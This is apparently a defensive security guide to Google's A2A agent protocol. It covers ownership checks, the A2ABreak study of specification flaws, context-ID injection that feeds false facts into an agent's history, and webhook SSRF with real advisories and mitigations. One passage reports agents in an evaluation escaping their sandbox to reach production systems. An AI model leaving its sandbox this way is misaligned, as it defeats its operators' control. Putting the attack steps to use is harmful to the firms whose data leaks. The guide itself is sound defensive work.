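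*Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*, by AuthZed, which sells authorization software, recommends modeling permissions as a graph of relationships. In the valve example, the lawyer belongs to the sourcing project, the task belongs to that project, and project members may read its tasks. When the lawyer leaves the project, removing that one relationship ends their access to all its tasks. This approach adds another service that must return the correct answer for every request. It also makes `ListTasks` harder to implement, because the server must find every task the caller can reach through the graph. AuthZed presents this as filling a gap, since version 1.0 "deliberately omits built-in authorization". AuthZed is right that the protocol supplies no authorization model, but section 13.1 does require the authorization check itself.

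### Gateways that use one identity for many users

A gateway is a server that passes on requests from many users. Suppose the purchasing firm and its rival both order supplier checks through the same gateway, a procurement platform that logs in to the vetting agent with one account. The vetting agent's server then records the platform as the owner of both firms' tasks. If the rival sends the valve check's ID through the platform, the ownership check passes.

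The vetting agent can't prevent this because it can't tell the two customers apart. The platform has to keep its own record of who started each task, make the same combined lookup before forwarding a request, and filter `ListTasks` results before returning them.

Giving each customer a separate account at the vetting agent would make the ordinary check work again. However, *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a proposal from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for AI agents, notes that this takes a lot of work across company boundaries. Somebody has to register a client with the partner, exchange a secret and manage it, and repeat this for every partner and every agent.

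The platform could instead forward each user's own access token, but that can give a sub-agent too much access. In AuthZed's example, an HR agent passes an employee's broad token to a sub-agent. The payroll database can't distinguish the sub-agent from the employee, so the sub-agent can read everything the employee can.

A token that names the user and the agents acting for them avoids both problems. AGNTCY's sample token does this with a field for the user and a nested field for the chain of agents. The vetting agent could then store the user as the task's owner and still identify the platform as the requester. This works only if an issuer the vetting agent trusts has signed the token. If the platform instead writes a customer's name in the message's metadata, the vetting agent has to trust the platform to name the correct customer, and it must reject the same field from everyone else.

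### The tenant field

A2A requests have an optional `tenant` field, a string for routing requests when several agents or tenants share one address. The client copies it from the Agent Card. The name could lead developers to make the serious mistake of assuming that the field isolates customers' data, because in software that serves many companies, a "tenant" is usually one customer whose data the software keeps separate. Ghumare notes that the protocol does not define a format for the field and leaves the design of multi-tenancy to the developer.

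A server can't use the `tenant` field to verify the caller, because anyone who can read the Agent Card can send the same string, and an attacker can try a different one. A programmer might still write a lookup that matches the task ID and the `tenant` value in the request. This resembles the combined lookup above, but the caller supplies both values, so an intruder who knows them gets the task.

A safe server determines the caller's tenants from the verified login and refuses the request if the `tenant` field names any other. It must still check that the caller owns the task, since one tenant may have thousands of users with their own tasks.

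### Permissions tied to a task

Even a correct ownership check controls only who may use a task, not what the remote agent may do while working on it. An agent with broad access to a company's systems has that access during every task, however small. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their sandbox and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had hijacked those agents. AGNTCY argues that attaching permissions to an agent, rather than to each task, allows this kind of access.

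AGNTCY already offers "task-based access control", but the "tasks" in its rules are names of tools, such as `gmail_find_email`, and a rule applies to all of an agent's work. Administrators list the tools that the agent may call, allow or deny each one, and mark some as needing a human's approval. The system evaluates these rules at each call, so a change can take effect immediately.

The proposal would add permissions for one A2A task. In AGNTCY's example, an agent requests permission to restart a payment service by moving its task to *auth-required*. The request travels up the chain of agents to an engineer, who approves it. An issuer then creates a token that contains the engineer's identity, the agents involved, the task ID, the single action "restart", the one service it applies to, and an expiry time. The token also identifies a cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds, so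 a copy of the token alone would be useless.

AGNTCY does not issue such tokens today. Three parts are missing: an agreed token format with rules for checking it, a connection between AGNTCY's approval prompts and A2A's *auth-required* state, and a standard way for clients to declare which operation they want. Clients need to declare the operation because an A2A message contains free-form content and no field that names the skill. The declaration must only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could use it to grant itself new ones.

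Adopting the proposal would take considerable work. Companies would have to run or trust an issuer, and every system that an agent calls would have to be able to process the new tokens. People would have to answer approval requests, which may arrive at night during a two-day task. A short expiry time limits the damage from a stolen token but works poorly for long tasks, and the proposal doesn't yet settle when an agent may reuse an approval. Servers could check only the named action, resource and task ID, because the engineer's overall objective would still be written in ordinary prose, which is too imprecise to enforce.

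These tokens also would not replace the ownership check. If an intruder can answer the question in the valve check, the vetting agent continues the same task under the same task ID, and any permission tied to that ID still applies. The tokens would stop the intruder from steering the agent into an action nobody had approved, but the agent could still use its approved access to investigate the wrong company.

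## Gaps that remain when each task has an owner

Fixing the vetting agent's ownership checks would stop the other customer from reading, answering or cancelling the valve check. Lotfi and colleagues, at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, looked for attacks that would still work. They assumed that every party obeys every MUST and SHOULD in the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. Their attacker has a valid login and sends only requests that the protocol allows. An attack that works under these assumptions points to a rule missing from the specification, so even carefully written servers could have the flaw.

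### How A2ABreak searched the specification

The A2ABreak tool uses language models to break the version 1.0 specification into 929 short formal statements and check each one against the text. Only 283 of these describe a state or a change of state. The tool builds them into a state machine, a map of every condition an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. The first draft had 38 states and 245 transitions, and merging duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. The map has far more states than a task does because it covers everything from finding an agent and logging in to the end of a task.

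Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then searched the map for weaknesses such as a sensitive transition with no permission check. A candidate counted only if it included a sequence of permitted steps, a security goal in the specification that the sequence violated, and a missing rule that would have stopped it. Five runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and three authors reviewed the other 16. They found one duplicate, overturned four because existing rules prevented the attack, and confirmed 11, or 73.3% of the 15 distinct candidates.

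These findings are about a text, and the researchers did not attack any deployed agent. They also judged their own results. They report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines the share of candidates that were real with the share of real flaws that the tool found. That score is correct only if the tool found every real flaw, and nobody knows how many it missed, so I would give it little weight.

The comparison with a simpler method is more informative. The same model, given the specification without the map, proposed nine attacks in two runs. All nine failed the same verification, mostly because the specification already forbade a step. The map seems to help, though nine candidates is a small sample.

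The count of 11 probably depends most on the tool's instruction to treat "vague delegation to implementations" as a missing rule rather than a design choice. A2A delegates a lot on purpose, and section 13.1 leaves authorization boundaries to each agent. A reader who accepts that choice could call some of the 11 findings unfinished work for implementers, though server operators have to do that work either way.

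### Entering a conversation through its context ID

The finding closest to task hijacking is cross-client context injection. It uses the context ID, which groups tasks into a conversation, and never touches the victim's task. In the valve example it would go like this:

1. On Monday the purchasing firm orders the valve check. The vetting agent keeps the conversation, including the supplier's name, under a context ID.
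2. The other customer logs in to its own account and calls `SendMessage` with the firm's context ID and no task ID. The message asks for a summary of the suppliers discussed so far.
3. The server checks that the context ID and task ID don't conflict. There is no task ID, so the request passes and the server creates a new task in the firm's context.
4. The vetting agent answers from the conversation's history, which gives the other customer the supplier's name and any findings so far.
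5. The other customer sends another message, stating that the valve maker now trades under a different registration number. This stays in the history. When the firm later orders a check on the parent company in the same context, the vetting agent may treat the false number as something the firm told it.

The new task in step 3 belongs to the other customer, so every later ownership check on it succeeds. The A2A Protocol specification recommends (SHOULD) that agents use the shared context to give relevant answers, and agents that do so are more exposed. An agent that keeps no history between tasks has no earlier content to leak.

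The attacker needs to know the context ID, which leaks in many of the same ways as a task ID. In the plain HTTP version of A2A, it can also leak through access logs, because a client that lists the tasks in a conversation puts the context ID in the URL.

Context IDs can also be easier to guess, because servers MAY accept ones that clients made up. In an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, one company describes building its context IDs from the names of the application, the user and the session. The remote agent then reads the user's name from the ID. The company warns that this works because it owns both ends of the connection. On a server open to outside customers, somebody could guess such an ID or put another user's name in it.

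A similar attack, which is not among the 11 findings, uses the `referenceTaskIds` field. A message can list related tasks there, and agents SHOULD use those tasks to understand the request. If the other customer starts its own task and lists the valve check as related, a server that checks only the message's main task ID could feed the firm's report to the model. The server also needs to check the customer's access to every task on the list.

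### Whether section 13.1 already forbids this

The authorization rules in section 13.1 open by covering operations that access or list "tasks and other resources", and they require an authorization check on every request. AGNTCY also reads the section as covering every A2A operation. Lotfi and colleagues' statement that the rules apply "exclusively to task operations" is therefore too strong.

However, a server could satisfy the general rule by checking only that the other customer is allowed to start tasks, which it is. The specification never states that a context is a resource, and it defines no operation for fetching one. The section's list of operations to restrict includes only task operations, so a programmer working from that list would have no reason to look up who created a context.

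Under another rule in the section, servers MUST limit results to what the caller may access. A summary of the firm's conversation seems clearly to be a result that the other customer may not access. If so, the specification already forbids step 4, and this half of the finding fails the researchers' own test that no existing rule prevents the attack. The rule doesn't obviously cover the false registration number in step 5, because the attacker writes that number and the rule is about results.

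I think the finding is a serious ambiguity that the specification should settle. The problem also occurs in practice. *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, by amit-raut, reports the same missing check in version 0.3.25 of the official Python library.

### Giving contexts an owner

The paper's remedy is to treat contexts like tasks. The server would record the authenticated client that created each context. If a message named a context that the caller neither owned nor had permission to join, the server would have to refuse it with an authorization error, without reading the context's history. Several clients could still share a context if its owner allowed it.

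The researchers tested this in Alloy, a modeling language whose software searches all cases up to a chosen size for one that breaks a stated rule. With A2A's existing protections in the model, Alloy found a violation of context ownership. After the researchers added the proposed check, it found none. This is decent evidence that the check works as intended, but it can't settle the argument over section 13.1, because the researchers had to decide what the existing protections were before modeling them.

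On a server that accepts context IDs from clients, an unknown ID starts a new conversation, so an authorization error would confirm that somebody else is using the ID. Multi-customer software commonly avoids this by looking up conversations by account and context ID together. The other customer would then get a new, empty conversation, even with the firm's exact ID. Two conversations could share an ID, so the operator's logs would have to record the account too.

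Using separate IDs for each connection also limits the damage from a leaked ID. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a product in which each broker, an agent that can pass requests on to others, generates its own context and task IDs for the requests it receives. An ID that leaks from one broker should therefore be little use at the next, but the broker that issued it still needs to check ownership.

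Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about context injection and about the loss of a user's identity as work passes through several agents. They wrote that the project's Technical Steering Committee "has responded" and is working with them on the specification, but they didn't publish the response.

The specification has changed since June, but it apparently still doesn't assign contexts an owner. Ghumare, who read it on August 17, 2026, describes a rule that the *auth-required* state does not by itself authorize any operation, and that an agent can't assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. A June copy of the A2A Protocol specification lacks this rule. Ghumare's guide mentions no owner for contexts, and it is unclear whether version 1.1, which Rijo lists as a release candidate, will add one.

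### A stream that stays open after access ends

Three more of the 11 findings arise because a task can last for days while people's permissions and the task itself change. Lotfi and colleagues list them in a table, with the kind of harm and the relevant sections, but don't describe the attacks or the fixes. The attack sequences here are therefore illustrations, and the fixes are general practice in web software, not the paper's proposals.

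A stream can keep delivering updates after its reader has lost access. Suppose the firm lets an outside consultant follow the valve check. On Tuesday afternoon the consultant calls `SubscribeToTask`, and the server checks the consultant's access and opens a stream. That evening the firm ends the contract and revokes the consultant's access. A new `GetTask` call would now fail, but the stream is still open, so on Wednesday the server sends the finished report through it.

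The server MUST authenticate every incoming request, but a stream counts as one request no matter how many updates it carries. The stream MUST close when the task ends, and a consultant whose connection drops can't open another, but neither limit helps if the connection lasts overnight.

The most direct remedy is to check access again before sending each update and close the stream if the check fails. Keeping the stream open but withholding updates would break the rule that every active stream on a task MUST receive the same events. The check adds one permission lookup per update. An agent that streams a long report in hundreds of pieces could cache the result for a few seconds, which would limit any leak to that time.

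A less demanding option is to close every stream after, for example, 15 minutes and make the client log in again. The consultant could then read updates for up to 15 minutes after losing access. Honest clients would have to reconnect often and might miss some status messages, but each new stream would still give them the stored outputs.

This finding covers only streams, but webhooks have the same problem and can be worse, because a webhook that the consultant registered on Tuesday would keep receiving updates without an open connection. The standard fields don't record who registered the address, so a carefully built server would store that itself and delete a person's webhooks when it removes their access.

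### Acting on a task that has changed

Another finding is a "time of check to time of use" flaw that involves several callers using one task. In this kind of flaw, a program checks that an action is allowed, something changes, and the program acts anyway.

On Tuesday at 10:00, the firm's buyer and lawyer both see the vetting agent's question about which company is the right one. The buyer answers it, and the agent resumes work. At 10:02 the agent pauses again because a database is down, and asks whether it may skip the sanctions search. The lawyer, who still has the first question on screen, writes "Yes, that's fine". The server checks that the lawyer may send messages and that the task is in *input-required*. Both checks pass, so the agent takes the reply as permission to skip the search.

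This example involves no attack, but a person with legitimate access could deliberately send a vague reply at the right moment to cause the same problem. The message identifies the task but has no standard field for the question it answers. Its unique `messageId` can help the server spot duplicates, but it doesn't help here because the two messages are different.

The usual remedy is a version number that goes up with every change to the task. The client sends back the version it last saw, and the server accepts the message only if that version is still current. If the lawyer saw version 7, the server would run something like this:

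```
UPDATE tasks
SET state = 'working', version = version + 1
WHERE id = @task_id AND owner = @caller
  AND state = 'input-required' AND version = 7
```

The buyer's answer and the second question have already moved the task past version 7, so the update changes nothing. The server rejects the message, and the lawyer's software fetches the new question. Because the database checks the conditions and applies the update in one step, two replies that arrive at the same time can't both succeed.

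In HTTP's standard form of this, the server labels each version with an `ETag` header and the client returns the label in `If-Match`. The A2A Protocol specification uses `ETag` for caching Agent Cards, but a task has no version field. Its status has an optional timestamp, which could be the same for two quick changes. A server would have to put the version number in a message's metadata or define an extension. It can mark an extension as required and refuse clients that don't support it, but then it works with fewer clients.

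Even without help from clients, a server can check permission and state and save the change in a single database transaction. That prevents two simultaneous replies from both being accepted as the answer to one question. It doesn't catch the lawyer's late reply, because the server can't tell which question the lawyer was reading.

Version numbers also protect only the task record. If the vetting agent has already paid for a search of court records, refusing a later message won't get the money back. An agent should therefore check the task again just before any step it can't undo, especially if somebody may have canceled the task.

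### Paused tasks with no time limit

The specification sets no limit on how long a task may stay in *input-required* or *auth-required*. Suppose the firm's webhook is down when the vetting agent sends its question. The vetting agent MAY stop trying after several failures. If the firm's agent doesn't poll, the task could wait for months, with the supplier's name and the webhook's secret still in the database. Anyone who later got past the ownership check could then answer the question in the firm's place.

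A hostile customer can create this situation deliberately by ordering checks that are bound to raise a question and never replying. The paper classes the finding as denial of service. At one task a minute, which many rate limits would allow, a single account would have 43,200 paused tasks after 30 days. The harm depends on how the server holds them. A database row for each task uses almost no resources, but an open connection or a running process for each could exhaust a machine.

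In a chain of agents, an agent that needs a credential can pause its task and pass the request up to its client, which may do the same. If the person at the top never replies, every task in the chain stays paused.

The obvious remedy is for the server to set a deadline when a task pauses, perhaps send a reminder, and end the task when the deadline passes. With a seven-day deadline, the hostile customer could hold at most about 10,080 paused tasks at that rate, and a cap on paused tasks per account would reduce this further. The specification doesn't prevent this, and the server could end the task as *rejected* or *failed*. The specification also allows contexts to expire. The remaining gap is mostly that clients can't count on any particular deadline.

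A deadline that is too short would hurt ordinary users. An approval request sent on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday, and a task that has ended can't resume. The firm could start a new task in the same context, but it might have to pay for the work again. Since A2A has no field for a deadline, the server should include the date in the message with its question. When the deadline passes, the server should send a last notification and then delete the webhook's secret.

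## How a webhook address can misdirect the remote agent's server

Suppose the vetting agent's other customer orders a supplier check and registers the webhook address `http://10.0.0.12:8080/jobs/nightly-backup/cancel`. Addresses beginning with 10 work only inside a private network, so the customer can't reach this one from the internet. The vetting company's server is on the same network as the machine at 10.0.0.12, so its notifications reach that machine. If the machine accepts every request from inside the network, it cancels the backup. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination the attacker chose.

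### What the attacker controls

The A2A Protocol specification fixes the form of a notification, but the client supplies much of its content.

| Part of the request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Method | Nobody: it is always POST |
| Destination | The attacker, including the port, the path and any parameters in the address |
| Timing | Mostly the attacker, who can start, answer or cancel the task |
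| `Authorization` header | The attacker, who supplies the scheme and the credentials |
| Body | The server writes the JSON, which may include text from the attacker's messages |

The `Authorization` header makes A2A notifications more dangerous than many other webhooks. The server MUST send whatever credentials the client registered, and an attacker can register the default password of an internal admin page. A login therefore protects an internal service only if the attacker doesn't know the credentials and can't guess them.

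The attacker has less control over the body. A notification may contain the whole task, including its history, so the attacker's words can reach the target. But they arrive as text inside a larger JSON structure. The server's software escapes any quotation marks that could end that text early, so a service that expects a top-level field called `command` won't find one.

### What the attacker learns

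No A2A operation returns the webhook's reply to the client. `GetTaskPushNotificationConfig` returns only the stored address and settings. Security engineers call this kind of attack blind SSRF, because the attacker can make the server send a request but can't read the response.

Some information can still leak out, most directly through a delivery log that customers can see. CIRCL (2026), in an advisory on the data-catalog software OpenMetadata, describes webhooks that users could point at internal hosts. The server reported the HTTP status code of each attempt. An attacker could use these codes to tell which pages exist and map the internal network one address at a time. An A2A server would have the same problem if its operator added a "last delivery failed with error 403" message to help customers fix their webhooks.

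Delays can also give an attacker information about internal addresses. A machine with no service on the chosen port usually refuses a connection within milliseconds, while an address that never answers makes the server wait for its full timeout. The attacker could register two webhooks on one task, first an internal address and then its own. If the server contacts them one after the other, the delay before the second notification shows how the first address responded. This doesn't work if the server sends notifications in parallel.

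### What a blind POST can do inside a network

Internal services that act on any POST are the most realistic targets. Many administrative interfaces put the whole command in the address and ignore the body. For example, Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has a control interface that stops a container when it receives a POST naming that container in the path. If an operator has exposed this interface on the internal network without a login, which is not the default, a notification could stop a neighboring container. Creating a container is harder because Docker requires specific fields in the body that a notification doesn't have.

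Some services also store whatever JSON they receive. A log collector or search index might accept a notification as a new record, letting the attacker plant false text that employees or other agents later read.

Another A2A agent on the internal network is a less obvious target. In the plain HTTP version of the protocol, a client starts work by sending a POST to `/message:send` with a JSON object whose main field is `message`. One of the four permitted notification bodies has the same field. A client may put the protocol version in the address instead of a header, so the attacker could include it in the webhook address. In principle, the internal agent could therefore receive a notification as a new instruction. This is unlikely because the vetting agent would have to push a bare message instead of the usual task or status update, and the internal agent would have to accept a message whose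 `role` field marks it as coming from an agent.

A webhook notification is poorly suited to stealing credentials from a cloud metadata service, the target that gets the most attention in discussions of SSRF. Programs on a rented cloud server use this service, usually at 169.254.169.254, to look up their own settings and temporary credentials, so a theft would be serious. The service gives out credentials only in response to GET requests, while notifications are POST requests. The current versions at Amazon, Google and Microsoft also require a special header that an A2A client has no field for. Even if the request succeeded, the credentials would go to the vetting company's server, which would not normally forward them to the attacker.

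A blind POST therefore mainly threatens the integrity and availability of internal systems. The damage it can do depends on what else is on the network, and it might do none if the server can reach only its own database.

### How redirects widen the attack

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which points the sender to another address. If the vetting company's server follows redirects, the attacker can register a harmless-looking public address it controls and redirect the notification from there to an internal one. Checking only the registered address would not prevent this.

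Redirects can also change the HTTP method. With the common codes 301 and 302, most HTTP software turns the POST into a GET and drops the body, while 307 and 308 preserve both. The attacker can therefore choose the method and reach services that respond only to GET, including older metadata services that need no special header, but still doesn't receive the reply.

Retries can then reveal whether the internal request worked. The attacker's machine receives the notification first and redirects it to the internal address. If that address returns an error, the vetting company's server may try again from the start, and the attacker sees a second request. If no second request arrives, the internal service probably accepted the redirected one.

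### The PinchTab flaw

PinchTab is a server that lets AI agents control a Chrome browser. It doesn't use A2A, but its optional task scheduler works similarly. A client submits a task with a `callbackUrl`, and the server sends a POST request to that URL when the task ends. OSV's *PinchTab has Unauthenticated Blind SSRF in Task Scheduler via Unvalidated callbackUrl* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the flaw in version 0.8.3 (CVE-2026-33619).

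When a client submitted a task, the code checked that the request named an agent and an action, but didn't check where the `callbackUrl` led. Before sending the notification, it checked only that the address used `http` or `https`. It didn't look up the host's IP address or refuse private addresses. It also used Go's default HTTP client, which follows redirects.

The demonstration in the advisory submitted a task to open a web page but left out the ID of the browser tab. The task failed 11 milliseconds after its creation, and PinchTab still sent the notification, because a failed task counts as finished. A public test site logged the POST, which contained a copy of the task. An attacker therefore doesn't need the server to do any useful work, and the same would be true of an A2A server that sends notifications about failed or rejected tasks.

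The demonstration sent its request to a public address. According to OSV, the same code could reach internal addresses. The demonstration didn't show that an attacker could read a response or steal cloud credentials.

Version 0.8.4 checks the `callbackUrl` when the client submits the task and again before sending. It rejects non-public addresses, connects only to the IP addresses it has checked, and doesn't follow redirects.

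The advisory rates the flaw 4.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The advisory's title includes the word "unauthenticated", but the rating is based on an attacker with high privileges. The scheduler is off by default, and submitting a task normally requires the server's master token, meant for administrators. Some operators run PinchTab without a token, but the OSV entry describes that as a separate mistake. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database with an entry under the same title, also shows a score of 5.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. That score includes a small loss of confidentiality, while the advisory's includes none. GCVE's record from September 26 lists an estimated 0.4% chance of exploitation, rounded.

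The score of 4.1 would be too low for most A2A servers, because there an ordinary customer can register a webhook. The CVSS formula makes it possible to see how much this matters by changing who can attack and leaving the rest of PinchTab's rating alone:

| Who can register a webhook | No loss of confidentiality | Small loss of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 4.1 (PinchTab's advisory) | 5.5 (National Vulnerability Database) |
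| Any customer with an account | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Anyone | 5.8 | 7.2 |

PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, had a flaw that belongs in the bottom right cell. OSV's *PraisonAI has Server-Side Request Forgery via Unvalidated webhook_url in Jobs API* (2026) describes a server that accepted any webhook address without requiring a login and sent a POST request there when the job finished. The flaw received a score of 7.2. The developers fixed it in version 4.5.128, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-60091* (2026) records that attackers could get around a later check by changing a host name's IP address after the server had checked it.

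### Similar flaws in other software

The same mistake recurs in products that let users choose a webhook. In October 2026, GCVE published an advisory on Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs. Any authenticated member of a project could direct its alerts to internal addresses, find out which services were reachable and send them signed POST requests. The signature could increase the harm if an internal service accepts anything that Trigger.dev has signed. A2A's `Authorization` header carries less of this risk because the attacker supplies its contents and so gains no new credential.

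Related flaws have turned up in MCP servers, which give AI applications access to tools and data. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organizations fixed SSRF flaws found by independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The five were Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's flaw, in a tool that connects agents to databases, received a score of 8.0. The tool's HTTP client neither restricted redirects nor checked the target's IP address.

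JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents, but only one checked the address against a list of approved domains. The other fetched any address the caller supplied.

Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently. Five cases support that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is because they all come from one researcher who was looking for them. They also differ slightly from webhook misuse, because an MCP tool that fetches a document normally returns it to the caller, which lets an attacker read internal pages, while an A2A notification only sends data.

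### Advisories against A2A software

No public advisory appears to describe SSRF through A2A push notifications. The closest one concerns a different part of the exchange. In September, IBM (2026) disclosed that ContextForge, a gateway that passes requests to A2A agents and MCP servers, could send requests to internal machines. The gateway checked addresses, but on its A2A route it didn't ensure it connected to the IP address it had checked. A user with few privileges could exploit this and receive the full response. IBM scored the flaw 8.2 and fixed it in version 1.0.9.

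*SSRF via AgentCard URL & Context ID Injection*, the pull request by amit-raut that reported missing context checks in the official Python library, also reported an SSRF flaw, which it rated 9.1. According to the pull request, the library's client sent requests to whatever address an Agent Card listed, without checking it. A malicious remote agent could use this flaw to attack the client's network.

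Few vulnerabilities are on record for other A2A libraries. In March 2026, the repository that hosts A2A Project's *Security Guide* for the official .NET library had no published advisories. CVELogic's *themanojdesai python_a2a CVE Vulnerabilities* lists one file-path flaw in a third-party Python library.

This absence is weak evidence that A2A servers are safe. The .NET library stores webhook addresses but leaves each application to send the updates, so a missing check would be a flaw in a company's private code. Companies often fix such flaws without publishing an advisory. A2A was also new, and in December 2025 Semgrep found few production deployments. It recommended watching for servers that send task updates to arbitrary targets.

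### Flooding somebody else's website

An attacker can also register a public address that belongs to a third party. If the other customer enters the address of a small hotel's booking site, the vetting company's server sends its notifications to the hotel. A2A Project's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, the guide to the 2025 versions, warns that this could turn servers into amplifiers for a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many requests from several sources overwhelm a site. *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, a 2026 version of the guide, repeats the warning.

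The amount of traffic is easy to estimate:

requests to the victim = registrations × updates per task × attempts per update

The specification sets no maximum number of notification configurations per task. If the attacker starts 100 tasks and registers the hotel's address 20 times on each, there are 2,000 registrations. With ten updates per task and four attempts per update, the hotel receives 80,000 requests. The attacker needs to send only about 2,000, because the first message of each task can carry one of its registrations. Each request from the attacker produces 40 to the hotel.

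A server could realistically make four attempts to deliver a notification. Docs.rs' *adk-server 0.9.0* documents an A2A library that retries a failed notification up to three times, after waits of one, two and four seconds. An uninvolved site is also more likely than a real webhook to trigger retries. The hotel's site will probably answer an unexpected POST with an error, and a server that waits for a success code will treat the delivery as failed.

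The number of updates varies more. In the 2025 guide, servers are expected to notify clients mostly of significant changes, such as a pause or the end of a task. But version 1.0 lets notifications carry the same events as a stream, so a server that delivers a report in 200 pieces could send 200 notifications for each registration.

The size of each notification matters too, since one may contain the whole task. If the finished report is 1 megabyte, sending one notification for each of the 2,000 registrations delivers 2 gigabytes to the hotel, while the registrations might total only a few megabytes.

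Sending 80,000 requests over ten minutes, about 133 a second, would barely affect a large website but might stop a small one from working. Attackers have easier ways to generate traffic, but this one hides their addresses from the victim. It also harms the vetting company, because the hotel's hosting provider may block the company's servers. Any real customer whose webhook is with the same provider would then stop receiving notifications.

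The price of a supplier check limits how many tasks an attacker can afford, but extra registrations on an existing task are probably free, so capping registrations per task is a simple and useful defense. With a cap of two, the same 100 tasks would produce 8,000 requests instead of 80,000.

The server can also limit how much it sends to any one destination. The specification allows it to stop after repeated failures, but if it counts failures separately for each registration, the traffic to the hotel continues until all 2,000 registrations have reached the limit. Counting by host name is better, though an attacker can create many host names that resolve to the hotel's IP address. Counting by IP address prevents this, but large hosting providers serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address, and a strict limit could delay notifications to honest customers who share it.

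### A2ABreak's finding on unverified addresses

Lotfi and colleagues list "Unverified Webhook URL" among their 11 findings. They classify it as denial of service and information disclosure, and trace it to section 13.2 of the specification, which covers push notification security. They give no attack sequence or remedy for it.

Section 13.2 recommends (SHOULD) that servers reject private, localhost and link-local addresses. The researchers assumed that every server follows every recommendation, so their finding must concern an attack that works despite this check, not just a request to a private address such as 10.0.0.12. Flooding the hotel is such an attack. The server will accept the hotel's address because it is public, like that of any legitimate webhook, and the check doesn't establish whether the client controls it.

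The same gap could explain the information disclosure. If the purchasing firm mistypes its own domain, or keeps using one it has let expire, the address won't look wrong to the vetting company. The server will send the supplier's name, the findings and the firm's webhook secret to whoever owns that domain.

The finding may not meet the researchers' own standard, which requires that no existing rule prevent the attack. Section 13.2 also recommends lists of approved addresses "where appropriate", and a server with such a list would refuse the hotel's address. But a service open to any new customer can't know in advance which domains its customers will use, so it could reasonably decide that a list isn't appropriate. For such a service, the project's 2025 guide recommends making the webhook prove that it is meant to receive notifications before the service sends any. Section 13.2 doesn't include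 this recommendation.

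## Checking a webhook address before sending to it

Section 13.2 of the A2A Protocol specification has only a few lines on which webhook addresses a remote agent should accept. Agents SHOULD validate webhook URLs to prevent SSRF, and the section lists three measures:

- Reject four ranges of IPv4 addresses: those that begin with 10, 127 or 192.168, and those from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. The specification writes the first range as 10.0.0.0/8, where the number after the slash is how many bits at the start of the address are fixed.
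- Reject localhost, which is the server's own machine, and link-local addresses, which work only within one network segment. The cloud metadata address 169.254.169.254 is link-local.
- Use lists of approved addresses "where appropriate".

The specification is stricter about files than about webhook addresses, requiring that implementations MUST validate file references in messages to prevent SSRF. The difference is hard to justify, because in both cases the client supplies an address and the server may connect to it. Agents also MUST validate all input parameters, but that rule doesn't define a valid webhook address.

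### What section 13.2 leaves out

A programmer who implements only what the section lists will fail to block several ways to reach an internal machine. OWASP's page on SSRF, *A10:2021* (2021), covers some of them.

| Case | Example | Section 13.2 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects | A public site that redirects to 10.0.0.12 | Not mentioned | Disable them |
| DNS rebinding | A host name whose address changes after the check | Not mentioned | Warns about it |
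| Private IPv6 addresses | Anything in fc00::/7 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| IPv4 addresses in IPv6 form | `::ffff:a00:c`, which means 10.0.0.12 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shared carrier addresses | Anything in 100.64.0.0/10 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

AGNTCY dates version 1.0.1 to May 2026, and a copy of the specification from June still has all five gaps.

The section also doesn't state that the server must look up a host name's IP address before testing it. GitLab's *GHSA-r2x7-427f-rq69* (2026) describes this mistake in a program called Ech0, which tested webhook addresses only if they were written as numbers. The name `10.0.0.1.nip.io` passed, although it resolves to 10.0.0.1.

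Private IPv6 addresses serve the same purpose as the 10.x range, and Amazon's metadata service has one, fd00:ec2::254. Internet providers use the carrier range for customers who share a public address, but some companies and cloud providers also use it internally. Alibaba Cloud's metadata service is in that range, at 100.100.100.200. *Security Fix*, the change to the official Python library that also proposed context checks, adds both ranges to its list of addresses to reject.

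IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form can get past a filter even when it lists the right ranges to block. *SVIXSEC-2026-0001* (Brown, 2026) describes such a flaw at Svix, a company that sends webhooks for other businesses. URLs put IPv6 addresses in square brackets. Python's URL parser removes the brackets, but Svix had moved its software to Rust, where the parsers keep them. The filter therefore didn't recognize the bracketed text as an address and never tested it. Svix fixed the flaw by removing the brackets before the test.

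OWASP advises against deny lists, because attackers have tools to get around them, and recommends listing permitted destinations instead. A service open to any customer can't list every permitted host, but it can accept only addresses that are reachable on the public internet. Standard registries list the address blocks that have special uses, and many programming languages have a function that tests for them. This check covers the three kinds of address in the table, as long as the software first converts any IPv6 address that contains an IPv4 address to its IPv4 form.

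However, an address test can't recognize an internal machine that has a public address. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) points out that some companies give internal machines public addresses and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders away. If the vetting company does this, it has to add its own public ranges to the addresses its server rejects.

### A procedure for every delivery

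The vetting company's server should follow these steps each time it sends a notification, including retries:

1. Parse the URL once and use the result in every later step. If one library checks the URL and another sends the request, they may disagree about which part is the host. Include Security gives the example `http://0.0.0.0:5000@127.0.0.1:8888/admin`, which leads to the second address because the text before the `@` is a login. A2A has separate fields for webhook credentials, so the server can refuse any URL that contains a login.
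2. Require HTTPS. The specification only recommends it for webhooks, so this will turn away some clients that follow every MUST. OWASP also recommends restricting the port. Allowing only port 443, the usual one for HTTPS, keeps the server away from most internal services, but it excludes customers who use another port.
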